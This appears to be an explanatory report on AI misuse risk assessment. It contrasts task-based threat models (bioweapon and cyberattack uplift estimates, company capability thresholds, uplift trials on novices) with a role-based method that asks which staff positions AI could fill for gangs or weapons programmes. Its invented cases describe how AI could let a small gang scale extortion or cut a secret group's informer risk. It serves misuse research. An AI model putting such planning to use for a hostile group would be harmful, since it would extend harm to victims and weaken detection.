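# Role substitution: assessing AI uplift to organisations by the staff positions it can fill

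## What does it mean to ask which staff positions AI can fill?

Role substitution is AI doing the work of a staff position that a person held or would otherwise have to hold. Analysts of AI misuse can use the idea to estimate how much AI adds to the abilities of a hostile organisation, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a state weapons programme. Most misuse researchers instead test whether AI makes a single difficult task achievable, such as carrying out a laboratory procedure or finding a software flaw. Asking which staff positions AI can fill can give a different answer about the same group.

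Suppose an invented gang of four people wants to break into companies' networks, copy private files and demand money for not publishing them. An analyst might describe the gang's work as a chain of steps: choose a victim, get into the network, find files worth taking, send the demand, negotiate, collect the payment. The four can manage most of these steps, but none of them is skilled enough to get into a well-defended network, which keeps large companies out of their reach. An analyst using this description would ask whether an AI system can do the break-in for them, and would conclude that if it cannot, the gang stays about as dangerous as it was.

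Another analyst might list the staff. The gang has a leader, a programmer, someone who moves the money, and a friend of the leader who does the remaining work. A larger criminal business would also have a researcher to study possible victims, a negotiator who writes well in the victims' languages, an administrator to keep the servers running, and a bookkeeper. The gang has nobody in those four positions. Suppose AI doesn't help with the hard step, the break-in, but can do the work of all four. The gang could then give up on large companies and extort dozens of small, badly defended ones at once, which four people could not keep track of on their own.

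Task-based and role-based assessments can both produce a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what means and along what route. Righetti (2025) builds such models in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* from four parts: the actor, the biological agent, the way the actor acquires it and the route to harm. He then identifies "hard steps", the technical barriers that stop most would-be attackers today and that AI might lower. This is a task-based assessment, in which the analyst breaks an attack into steps and judges which of them AI makes possible or easier. In a role-based assessment, the analyst lists the organisation's positions, judges which of them AI can fill, and works out what the organisation could do with the fuller staff.

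A task is a piece of work with a recognisable end, such as translating a letter. A position is a continuing place in an organisation, with its own tasks, responsibilities, access and relationships of trust. The bottleneck is the step or position that limits what the whole effort can achieve. For the gang, it is the break-in when the targets are large companies, but more likely the leader's time when they are small ones.

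Task-based assessments also account for staff, but as a starting condition. Righetti sorts possible attackers into five types by headcount, training and budget. The lowest type is one to five people with no more than an undergraduate degree and a budget between $10,000 and $1 million. Higher types include groups with tens of relevant PhDs, and the highest is a world-class team with the best facilities. The analyst chooses a type and then considers what AI does for the people in it. A role-based assessment lets the headcount vary. If AI can fill enough positions, a group of five might work like a group of twenty without recruiting anyone, although its budget and building would stay the same.

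A list of staff positions can also help an analyst notice uses of AI outside the hard step. In *The PPOu Framework*, a scheme for judging how likely a given misuse is, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) describe a hypothetical case in which researchers worry that terrorists will have a language model design a new chemical weapon. The terrorists instead use it to plan logistics, including the timing, the location and how team members should communicate. An analyst looking only at the chemistry would miss this use, but a list of positions would include the planner.

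### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with AI than with the next best help available. If a chatbot gives the gang's programmer a useful answer, that counts as uplift only to the extent that a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable acquaintance would have done worse. Goldstein and Sastry make the same point about weapons, arguing that a system that reliably produces dangerous instructions adds little if a simple web search does too. For cyberattacks, they list three things to compare an AI system with: specialised software, one person using that software, and a large team of people and machines. It makes sense to compare a system with human experts if the worry is that it might carry out attacks by itself, and with existing software if it is good at one technique.

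The choice of comparison can change within a single document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for the company's most advanced models. For chemical and biological weapons, it compares a model with public information and search engines in the lowest tier, and with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 in the next tier up, where its examples liken the model's help to direct contact with a subject expert. The middle tier for cyberattacks is closer to a role-based view. It covers substantial uplift to "small organizations by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", so the comparison is with what the organisation could manage before. But OpenAI describes the bottlenecks as work to automate, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and doesn't mention who in the organisation would otherwise have done it.

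Baselines also change over time. Researchers usually measure uplift by comparing a group given AI with a group given ordinary internet access, sometimes specified as the online resources of 2023. But it is hard to keep the second group free of AI because, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out, search engines now have AI built in and AI has written a growing part of the web.

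*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists definitions of "uplift" that contradict one another. RAND, a US research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between one model and the next. The paper avoids "uplift" as a label because the word implies improvement, when AI may make no difference or leave people worse off. This objection is fair, and the paper's remedy is to name the comparison every time.

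Some modellers write the comparison as a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which covers cyberattacks, defines "volume uplift" as

(attempts with AI × actors with AI) ÷ (attempts at baseline × actors at baseline).

If AI let the invented gang make thirty attempts a year instead of three, and the number of gangs stayed the same, volume uplift would be ten. The paper treats "target uplift", the move to larger and perhaps better-defended victims, as a separate matter with no simple equation. Filling the gang's vacancies would increase the number of attempts but might not change the kind of victim it attacks. An analyst who reports only one type of uplift can therefore make the same change look very large or negligible.

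The obvious comparison for an AI system in a staff position is a person hired to do the same job. To hire a human negotiator, the gang would have to find one, pay them and trust them not to go to the police. A legitimate company can advertise the job and fill it within weeks. The same AI system, equally good at the work, may therefore give the company a modest saving but give the gang a negotiator it could not otherwise get.

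### Helping, automating, substituting and adding

People who discuss AI and work often run together four different changes, and it matters a good deal which of them is under discussion.

AI can help a worker. The gang's programmer writes code faster with an assistant, but still decides what to write and whether it is good enough. AI can also automate some of a worker's tasks. If software sorts the stolen files, the friend who used to sort them has time for something else. The friend's position survives, though it may change. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes jobs as bundles of tasks that one person can do most efficiently together: "Remove some tasks from the bundle and the rest of the job changes." *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the US economic think tank EIG, similarly warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing off whatever AI can do. The remaining work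 may grow or turn into different work.

Role substitution goes further, with AI filling a position that a person once held. Suppose the gang had a bookkeeper who left, and AI now keeps the books without anyone in that position. In role addition, AI fills a position that the organisation could never fill before. For example, AI might serve as a negotiator who can write in five languages, which the gang never had and had no prospect of finding.

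Hospitals offer a useful test for distinguishing substitution from help, because they have spent decades moving work from doctors to other staff. Van den Brink, Kouwen and colleagues (2019), in *An activity analysis of Dutch hospital-based physician assistants and nurse practitioners*, separate substitution from delegation. In substitution, the transfer is lasting, and the task becomes part of the new person's normal schedule and fully their responsibility. In delegation, the new person does the task occasionally and on the doctor's behalf, and the doctor can step in. Much current use of AI is delegation in this sense. If the gang's leader has to set every task and check every answer, the AI has not filled the negotiator's position, and the leader is still doing that job part-time with the AI's help.

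Role addition also has a rough counterpart in health policy. The WHO sorts direct changes to professional roles into enhancement, substitution, delegation and "innovation", which means introducing a new type of worker. The OECD's *Skill mix and policy change in the health workforce* uses much the same four categories. But innovation in a hospital creates a new kind of job, whereas the position that AI adds to a gang may be ordinary elsewhere and unavailable only to the gang.

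Of the four changes, role addition should matter most to groups that could never recruit enough people. When a company replaces its bookkeeper with AI, it mainly saves money, because the books would have been done anyway. A secretive group has few sympathisers, little money and no way to advertise, and any new member might expose it, so many of its positions have always been empty. If AI fills one, the group gets work done that nobody was doing before. An analyst looking for displaced workers would miss this, because nobody loses a job.

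### What a position contains beyond its tasks

Official definitions of jobs tend to assume that a human does them. The International Labour Organization defines a job as a set of tasks and duties for one person, a definition reproduced by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. US federal law (*5 USC 5102*) defines a position as the work, "consisting of the duties and responsibilities, assignable to an employee", and an employee as an individual. By that standard no AI system can hold a position, so saying that AI "fills" one means that it does the work.

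The *Position* entry in the NHS Data Dictionary, from the records system of England's health service, defines a position as a post that the organisation has approved for an employee to fill. A separate record, the assignment, ties a particular person to the post. The post therefore exists even when it is empty, which makes it possible to count vacancies. Two people can also share one post and divide its duties. In principle, a person and an AI system could split a position in the same way.

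A position contains at least five things besides its tasks.

- **Continuing responsibility.** The gang's administrator has to notice that a server has failed on a Sunday night, when nobody has asked. A system that only answers questions cannot do this. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a series of actions with tools, comes closer.
- **Choosing what to do next.** US law ranks federal jobs partly on this. In the U.S. Code's *Basis for grading positions*, the lowest grade works under immediate supervision with "little or no latitude for the exercise of independent judgment", and the highest of the fifteen has very wide latitude.
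- **Physical presence.** Somebody has to collect the parcel or stand in the room.
- **A legal identity.** Leases, bank accounts and employment contracts need a name that belongs to a person or a registered body.
- **The trust of others.** Colleagues, suppliers and customers have to be willing to act on what the holder of the position tells them.

Trust is perhaps the easiest of these to underrate. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, distinguishes jobs that are bundles of tasks from careers, such as a senior manager's, that are bundles of relationships and draw their value from authority and trust. The economics newsletter article *The task is not the job* (Silicon Continent) similarly argues that organisations allocate authority and settle conflicts as well as process information, and that AI that helps with this work does not necessarily replace the people who do it. Cohen (2016), in *Jobs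 as Gordian Knots*, describes jobs as systems of ties to other jobs, to the organisation and to the world outside it. If that is right, removing one person affects several others.

An AI bookkeeper will not steal from a criminal gang or boast about its crimes. But the company that hosts the model may be able to read the gang's prompts, and Goldstein and Sastry count this kind of monitoring among the main ways of discovering misuse. Unless the gang ran a model on its own machines, it would replace the risk of a human informer with the risk that the host reports it.

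Positions also differ in how much of each ingredient they need. A translator's position is nearly all tasks, while a courier's is nearly all presence. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that the effect of AI on an occupation depends on how hard it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest of the job. In the gang, this may be easy. AI could do the desk work of the researcher, the negotiator and the bookkeeper, and the leader's friend could provide a name, a face and a pair of hands for all three. Analysts could reasonably disagree on whether this counts as three positions filled or as one person with too much work.

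### Where the term comes from

No established method for assessing AI misuse is called "role substitution". The phrase is a health staffing term. *From staff-mix to skill-mix and beyond*, a review of how health services deploy their workers, uses it for people working across the traditional boundaries between professions, as when nurses take over work from doctors. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) does deal with AI taking over human work, and treats it as an organisation's decision about cost and risk, with technical capability as only one part. Its model leaves out political and legal responses to AI, which would weigh heavily in that decision for a gang or a clandestine weapons programme.

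Role substitution, as a way of analysing hostile organisations, draws on three bodies of work. Historians of weapons programmes have recorded who staffed them and whose absence held them back. Labour economists study which parts of a job a machine can take over and what happens to the rest. AI companies and security researchers publish accounts of the work that criminals and state hackers have given to AI. None of these groups set out to test whether their findings can be used to forecast what a gang with AI staff could do.

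## How do task-based threat models work, and what have their tests found?

A task-based assessment has four stages. The analyst chooses an actor and a harm, splits the attack into steps, tests AI on the steps that seem hardest, and uses the results to estimate how much AI changes the probability of an attack or the expected damage from one. AI companies regularly publish work on the first three stages, but work on the fourth is much rarer. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that few published models explain how an AI system's hacking abilities would lead to harm. Righetti's GovAI report on bioterrorism found only limited attempts to turn test results into estimates of risk.

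A simple calculation shows why analysts are interested in the hardest step of an attack. Suppose an attack has six steps, all of which must succeed, and a group has a 90% chance of completing each of the first five and a 10% chance of completing the last. If the steps are independent, the group's chance of completing the attack is 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or 5.9%. AI that made one of the easy steps certain would raise this to 6.6%, while AI that raised the chance of completing the hard step to 50% would raise it to 29.5%. An analyst with a limited testing budget would therefore sensibly spend it on the hard step.

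The calculation assumes that the group makes one attempt and that its staff stays the same. It also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next, although a person who is good at one laboratory procedure is probably good at others.

### From test results to expected damage

Righetti models an attempt by one person or a very small group to make a virus and start an epidemic. The hard parts are finding a virus that could cause an epidemic, having the laboratory skill to make it, and planning the operation without getting caught. An AI system that taught the laboratory skills would be an "AI Lab Coach", and one that helped with the planning would be an "AI Ops Coach".

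He defines both by test results. AI counts as a lab coach when a randomised trial finds that it enables a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make a virus as complex as influenza. It counts as an ops coach when a panel of experts judges the attack plans it helps to write "satisfactory".

Four of the model's six inputs vary with a person's level of education: the number of people at that level, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would still catch or stop, and the share who would try in a given year. The other two are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%, and the number of deaths if it does, which he puts at about 2.5 million. He drew on past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

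The table gives his central values for the first two inputs. The last two rows give their product, before allowing for anyone the authorities stop.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM bachelor's degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share able, with both AI coaches | 40% | 11% | 1% |
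| People able, baseline | 30,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| People able, with both AI coaches | 60,000 | 2.2 million | 2 million |

Nearly all the newly capable people lack a biology doctorate. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the small share of them who try in any year and leave the share among biology PhDs unchanged. Under these assumptions, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped to identify new viruses, he estimates that expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year.

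These totals are very uncertain. The 90% range for the baseline probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, and with AI it runs from 0.15% to 13%. The totals also don't equal the product of the central values. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. He takes his totals from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value from each input's range to produce a spread of results. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000.

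Righetti therefore counts how many people across the whole population could carry out an attack. AI increases that number, but each attacker still acts alone or in a very small group. The word "coach" fits because, in the previous section's terms, the AI helps the attacker rather than filling a position of its own.

The worm study has a similar structure. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The study covers worms that damage data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread worldwide in 2017. GovAI's researchers divide the risk into possible attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. They identify the development of "elite exploits" as the primary bottleneck. These are ways into widely used software that let a worm spread without any action by the user.

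They then suppose that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled actors to get past this bottleneck, and conclude that this would plausibly add billions of dollars in damage a year. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters estimated the chance that at least one worm attack in 2026 would cause $10 billion or more in damage. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that the capability was widely available. Their median for total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help. As in Righetti's model, AI's main effect is to raise the share of people who can get past the bottleneck.

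*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* comes closer to counting work. It covers nine kinds of cyberattack, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the best state institutions, and combines four factors for each:

expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success.

To estimate the probability of success, the modellers break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that analysts have also used to classify the activity of banned AI accounts. They use threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to set a baseline with little or no AI. Then they estimate how each factor would change if an AI system reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking problems. For one of the nine scenarios, they ran a Delphi study, in which nine security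 experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The modellers also used language models to simulate experts and produce more estimates, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the total risk was higher with the AI of 2025 than at baseline. It rose further when the modellers assumed an AI system that could reliably solve every problem in the two benchmarks. All four factors contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The paper recommends against using its exact figures for decisions.

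The second factor, attempts per actor per year, is a rough measure of working time, so the formula would count any extra attempts that a fuller staff allowed the invented gang to make. But the benchmarks consist of hacking problems and provide no evidence on whether AI can do a gang's bookkeeping, so the model can reflect any effect of fuller staffing only through the experts' judgement. The experts' estimates also varied much more for quantities, including the number of attempts, than for probabilities. The model's estimates are therefore least certain for the factors that extra staff would most obviously affect.

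### The thresholds that companies use

AI companies mostly manage misuse without the fourth stage. They define a capability threshold in advance, test each new model against it and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* criticises this practice for not measuring the risk itself, which makes it impossible to know how much the safeguards reduce it.

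Anthropic's current wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release at the "High" level, and for safeguards during development as well at the "Critical" level.

| Threshold | Actor | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of weapon | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploy it |
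| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Develop a new chemical or biological weapon and deploy it |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or an AI system connected to equipment, with nobody intervening | For the expert, develop a highly dangerous new threat; for the AI system, produce a regulated or new biological threat |
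| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | None specified | Remove bottlenecks to larger operations by automating whole attacks, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | An AI system with tools, working without human intervention or from a broad goal | Find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems, or carry out new kinds of attack |

The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons specify both a task and the kind of person attempting it. The lower ones cover people with little training working on known weapons, and the higher ones cover experts or well-funded teams working on new weapons. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe the targets and the degree of automation in much more detail than the attacker. A cybersecurity threshold can therefore apply to both a gang and an intelligence agency, even though the same model might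 help one far more than the other.

Even when a threshold specifies an actor and a task, it can be hard to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. This gap is serious because Righetti's estimates depend on that share, and his figure of ten percentage points is one value that could fill it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would turn biology into a weapon and can't definitively predict misuse.

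Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closest to a role-based assessment. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose scarcity now prevents such weapons. The test is whether a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs could use the model to do what it would otherwise need to recruit a world-leading specialist for. Anthropic suggests that only some hundreds of such specialists exist, and the baseline is a world with the best AI of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to follow the threat more closely. The March 2025 version of the policy included a separate threshold for AI that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

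This is role substitution for one position, which Anthropic chose because it is the bottleneck. The threshold covers only the specialist's work, with the rest of the team unchanged, so a model that could do the work of the team's administrators, buyers and junior researchers, but not the specialist's, would stay below it.

Both companies use broader staffing comparisons for their own research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at up to about five times the cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement covers AI whose effect is equivalent to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Neither company applies such a broad comparison to a criminal or terrorist group. The companies have the advantage of knowing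 their own staff lists, which an outside analyst of a secretive group lacks.

OpenAI's wording may soon change. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity capability for Astra, a model in development. Eleven days later, OpenAI said that its framework no longer fits the systems it is building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It doesn't appear to have published a replacement. It still used the existing levels when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026).

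### Tests on questions and plans

The easiest way to test AI on a hard step is to give it an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test, from early 2025, contains expert-written questions about practical virology, some with images. Human experts score about 22%. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 57% and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%.

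A high score is evidence that a model can answer an expert's questions, but a novice may not know how to ask those questions or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Researchers have to test people to learn whether they do better with AI.

RAND published an early study of this kind in 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams play attackers and plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The study used language models from 2023, so its result has little bearing on current ones. Its design is still useful, because the participants worked in teams and had to plan an operation as well as answer scientific questions. But the researchers didn't test whether a smaller team with AI could match a larger one without it.

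Anthropic ran a comparable trial in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed no human uplift trials for the six other companies in its comparison.

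Partly because of this trial, Anthropic decided that it couldn't rule out Claude Opus 4 giving meaningful help to people with basic technical backgrounds. It therefore released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Expert red-teaming and several sets of questions also informed the decision.

Later trials have covered more advanced work. Anthropic lists a virology trial among the tests for its next level of risk, ASL-4, and has also run a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial". In the virology trial reported in *Section 2*, participants wrote laboratory protocols with AI help, and graders counted the critical failures. Participants using the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, did best, averaging 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures compare models with one another,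 so they don't show how much AI adds to what a person could do with the internet. Participants also did better with Opus 4.5 than with its successor, which suggests that the averages are noisy. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by AI and likely to succeed.

Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, but it was less certain how much the model might speed up the work of people who already have the expertise. Uplift to experts is harder to test. A novice either completes a procedure or doesn't, but an expert might have completed it anyway, and AI would help by saving months or avoiding wrong turns, which a two-day trial could easily miss.

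### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest test of hands-on work took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could do without the filters an ordinary user might meet.

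Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, using harmless substitutes, on five tasks that represent the main stages of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed significance, but became significant when the researchers counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at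 this task about six days sooner.

Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of these, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the AI group. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The two results are compatible, because AI could help novices start sooner and get further without helping many more of them finish within eight weeks.

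The trial was also too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the main result runs from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. A 2.6-fold increase on the internet group's 6.6% would be about 17%, a gain of roughly ten percentage points. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, uses a gain of that size to define his lab coach. The two figures are not directly comparable, because making a dangerous virus from start to finish would be harder than the trial's separate tasks. But the null result doesn't prove that the models of 2025 were far below his threshold.

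Experts also forecast the results poorly. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. All three risk models depend on judgements of this kind, although one wrong forecast is hardly enough to discredit them. But growing cells proved much easier than the researchers had expected, even though it was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and from colleagues that is hard to write down. The importance of tacit knowledge in past weapons programmes remains in dispute.

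AI's help fell short partly because of the models and partly because of their users. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for routine work but often made errors in the task that required precise genetic design. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the AI group's confidence in AI fell between the second week and the eighth. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI, but everyone in the trial was close to a novice, so this finding has little bearing on trained scientists.

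Newer models may well do better. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got OpenAI's GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covered two forms of a model several generations later, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic releases both forms because of the model's abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and the generally available Fable has extra safeguards. The gains on virology questions suggest that a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect, but the models used in 2025 also did well on such questions.

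The trial's design limits what we can learn from it about organisations, whichever model the participants use. Its thirty-nine four-hour sessions total 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, which is long for an AI trial but short for a weapons project. The participants couldn't divide the work among themselves, and the organisers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask for outside help. The three central tasks were separate exercises, so nobody had to use the results of one to plan the next or decide when to abandon a failing approach.

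The organisers also did much of the work. They found and equipped the laboratory, stocked the materials, trained everyone in safety, scheduled the sessions, paid the participants and had two coordinators carry the samples. A hostile group would need people for most of this work, and would have to do it without attracting attention. AI might have helped to draw up the schedule or keep the accounts, but the participants never had to do either.

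## How is a role-based assessment carried out?

A role-based assessment starts with an organisation's staff, including those who do the kind of supporting work that the laboratory trial's organisers handled themselves. There is no standard procedure, but an analyst can assemble one from studies of lawful workplaces, where researchers already break jobs into tasks and judge which of those tasks AI could do. For a hostile organisation, the analyst also has to consider empty positions and how hard it is to recruit people for them.

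1. List the organisation's positions, including the empty ones, with the number of people and the weekly hours in each.
2. List each position's tasks and how long they take, along with anything else the position requires, such as physical presence, a legal signature or a supplier's trust.
3. Grade how far AI can fill each position.
4. Add the time that people will spend instructing the AI, checking its work and correcting it.
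5. Merge the remaining human work into as few jobs as possible.
6. Recalculate the headcount, the cost and the time the organisation takes to do its work.
7. Compare the result with simply hiring someone.

The merging step is easy to overlook. If AI does half the work in each of six desk jobs, three people could do the rest, but an analyst who stopped at the grades would report that AI had filled none of them. Merging has limits, because someone who reads contracts well may be unable to check accounts, and nobody can be in two places at once.

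### The grading scale

A workable scale has five grades.

| Grade | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Nothing that saves time | The whole job |
| Helps | Speeds up some tasks | The whole job, in fewer hours |
| Does most under supervision | Most of the work, on instruction | Set the tasks, check the results and do the rest |
| Fills it | All the work, including noticing what needs doing | Step in occasionally |
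| Adds it for the first time | Work for which the organisation could never find anyone | Depends on how much of the work the AI can do |

The last grade depends on what the AI can do and whether the organisation could ever find a person for the job, so an analyst should record both for every position.

A position's grade also depends on more than the average of its tasks. AI might do all of a clerk's paperwork, but if the clerk also has to sign for deliveries, the organisation still needs the clerk unless somebody else can sign.

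### An invented purchasing office

In an invented example, an office of ten people buys goods illegally for a larger organisation. Each person works 40 hours a week. Six hold desk positions, in which they compare prices, write letters, translate replies and keep the accounts. The other four hold positions that need physical presence, a signature or personal trust. The desk positions take 240 hours a week and the other four take 160.

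Suppose AI can do 75% of the desk work, or 180 hours, under supervision. People still have to do the other 60 hours and spend 30 more checking the AI's work. Those 90 hours amount to two and a quarter full-time jobs, so the office needs three people for desk work instead of six. Its headcount falls by 30%, from ten to seven.

AI now does 45% of the office's original 400 hours, but the headcount falls by less than that. Staff spend 30 of the saved hours, or 7.5% of the original total, on checking. The three desk workers also have 30 spare hours between them, because the office needs the third worker for only a quarter of full-time hours but has to employ them full-time. It could save more by hiring a part-timer it trusted.

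A group that has only the four has the contacts and can provide the signatures, but has nobody to do the desk work. To do the same work as the office, it would have to recruit six people without AI, or three with it. The AI does the same work in both cases, but it saves the office three wages and saves the group from having to find three more recruits.

The four could also try to manage alone. Each would have to work 62.5 hours a week with AI, which people can keep up for a while, compared with 100 hours without it. This assumes they know enough to do the remaining desk work and recognise the AI's mistakes.

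Both assumptions about the AI affect the answer. If AI does a share *a* of the desk work, and each hour's worth of that work takes *c* hours to check, then

desk workers needed = 6 × (1 − *a* + *ac*), rounded up.

In the example, *a* is 0.75 and *c* is one-sixth, or ten minutes of checking for each hour of work. The table shows how many desk workers the office needs under other assumptions, with their total weekly hours in brackets.

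| AI's share of desk work | 5 minutes' checking per hour | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 (130) | 4 (140) | 4 (160) | 5 (180) |
| 75% | 2 (75) | 3 (90) | 3 (120) | 4 (150) |
| 90% | 2 (42) | 2 (60) | 3 (96) | 4 (132) |

If checking takes half an hour for every hour's work, raising the AI's share from 75% to 90% doesn't reduce the number of people needed. If checking takes as long as the work, AI saves no time at any share. An analyst who has evidence on what AI can do, but not on how long people take to check it, could therefore be wrong by two people out of six. The formula also treats desk hours as interchangeable and leaves out mistakes in one position that spoil the work of another.

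Cost and time may not change in proportion to headcount. If each person costs $1,000 a week and the AI costs $500 (invented figures), the office's weekly costs fall from $10,000 to $7,500, or by 25%. The time to complete a purchase may hardly change. If a supplier needs a month to deliver, faster paperwork will save a few days at most.

For a secret group, the comparison with hiring also has to include the risk of informers. Suppose each recruit has an independent 5% chance of exposing the group. If AI filled three of six positions, the chance that at least one recruit exposes the group would fall from 26% to 14%. The analyst would have to weigh this reduction against the chance that the AI's provider reports the group.

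### How researchers grade lawful jobs

The most widely used grades come from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, first released in 2023. For each task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, raters judge whether AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could save that much time by itself, 0.5 if the system would need additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is an average across its tasks.

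Researchers call this score "exposure". It measures time saved, so a high score is evidence that AI helps with a job but only weak evidence that AI could fill the position. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2023 study's estimate that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, but only 19% had half or more. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives average scores from the same source, ranging from 0.069 for construction and extraction jobs to 0.741 for computing and mathematical jobs.

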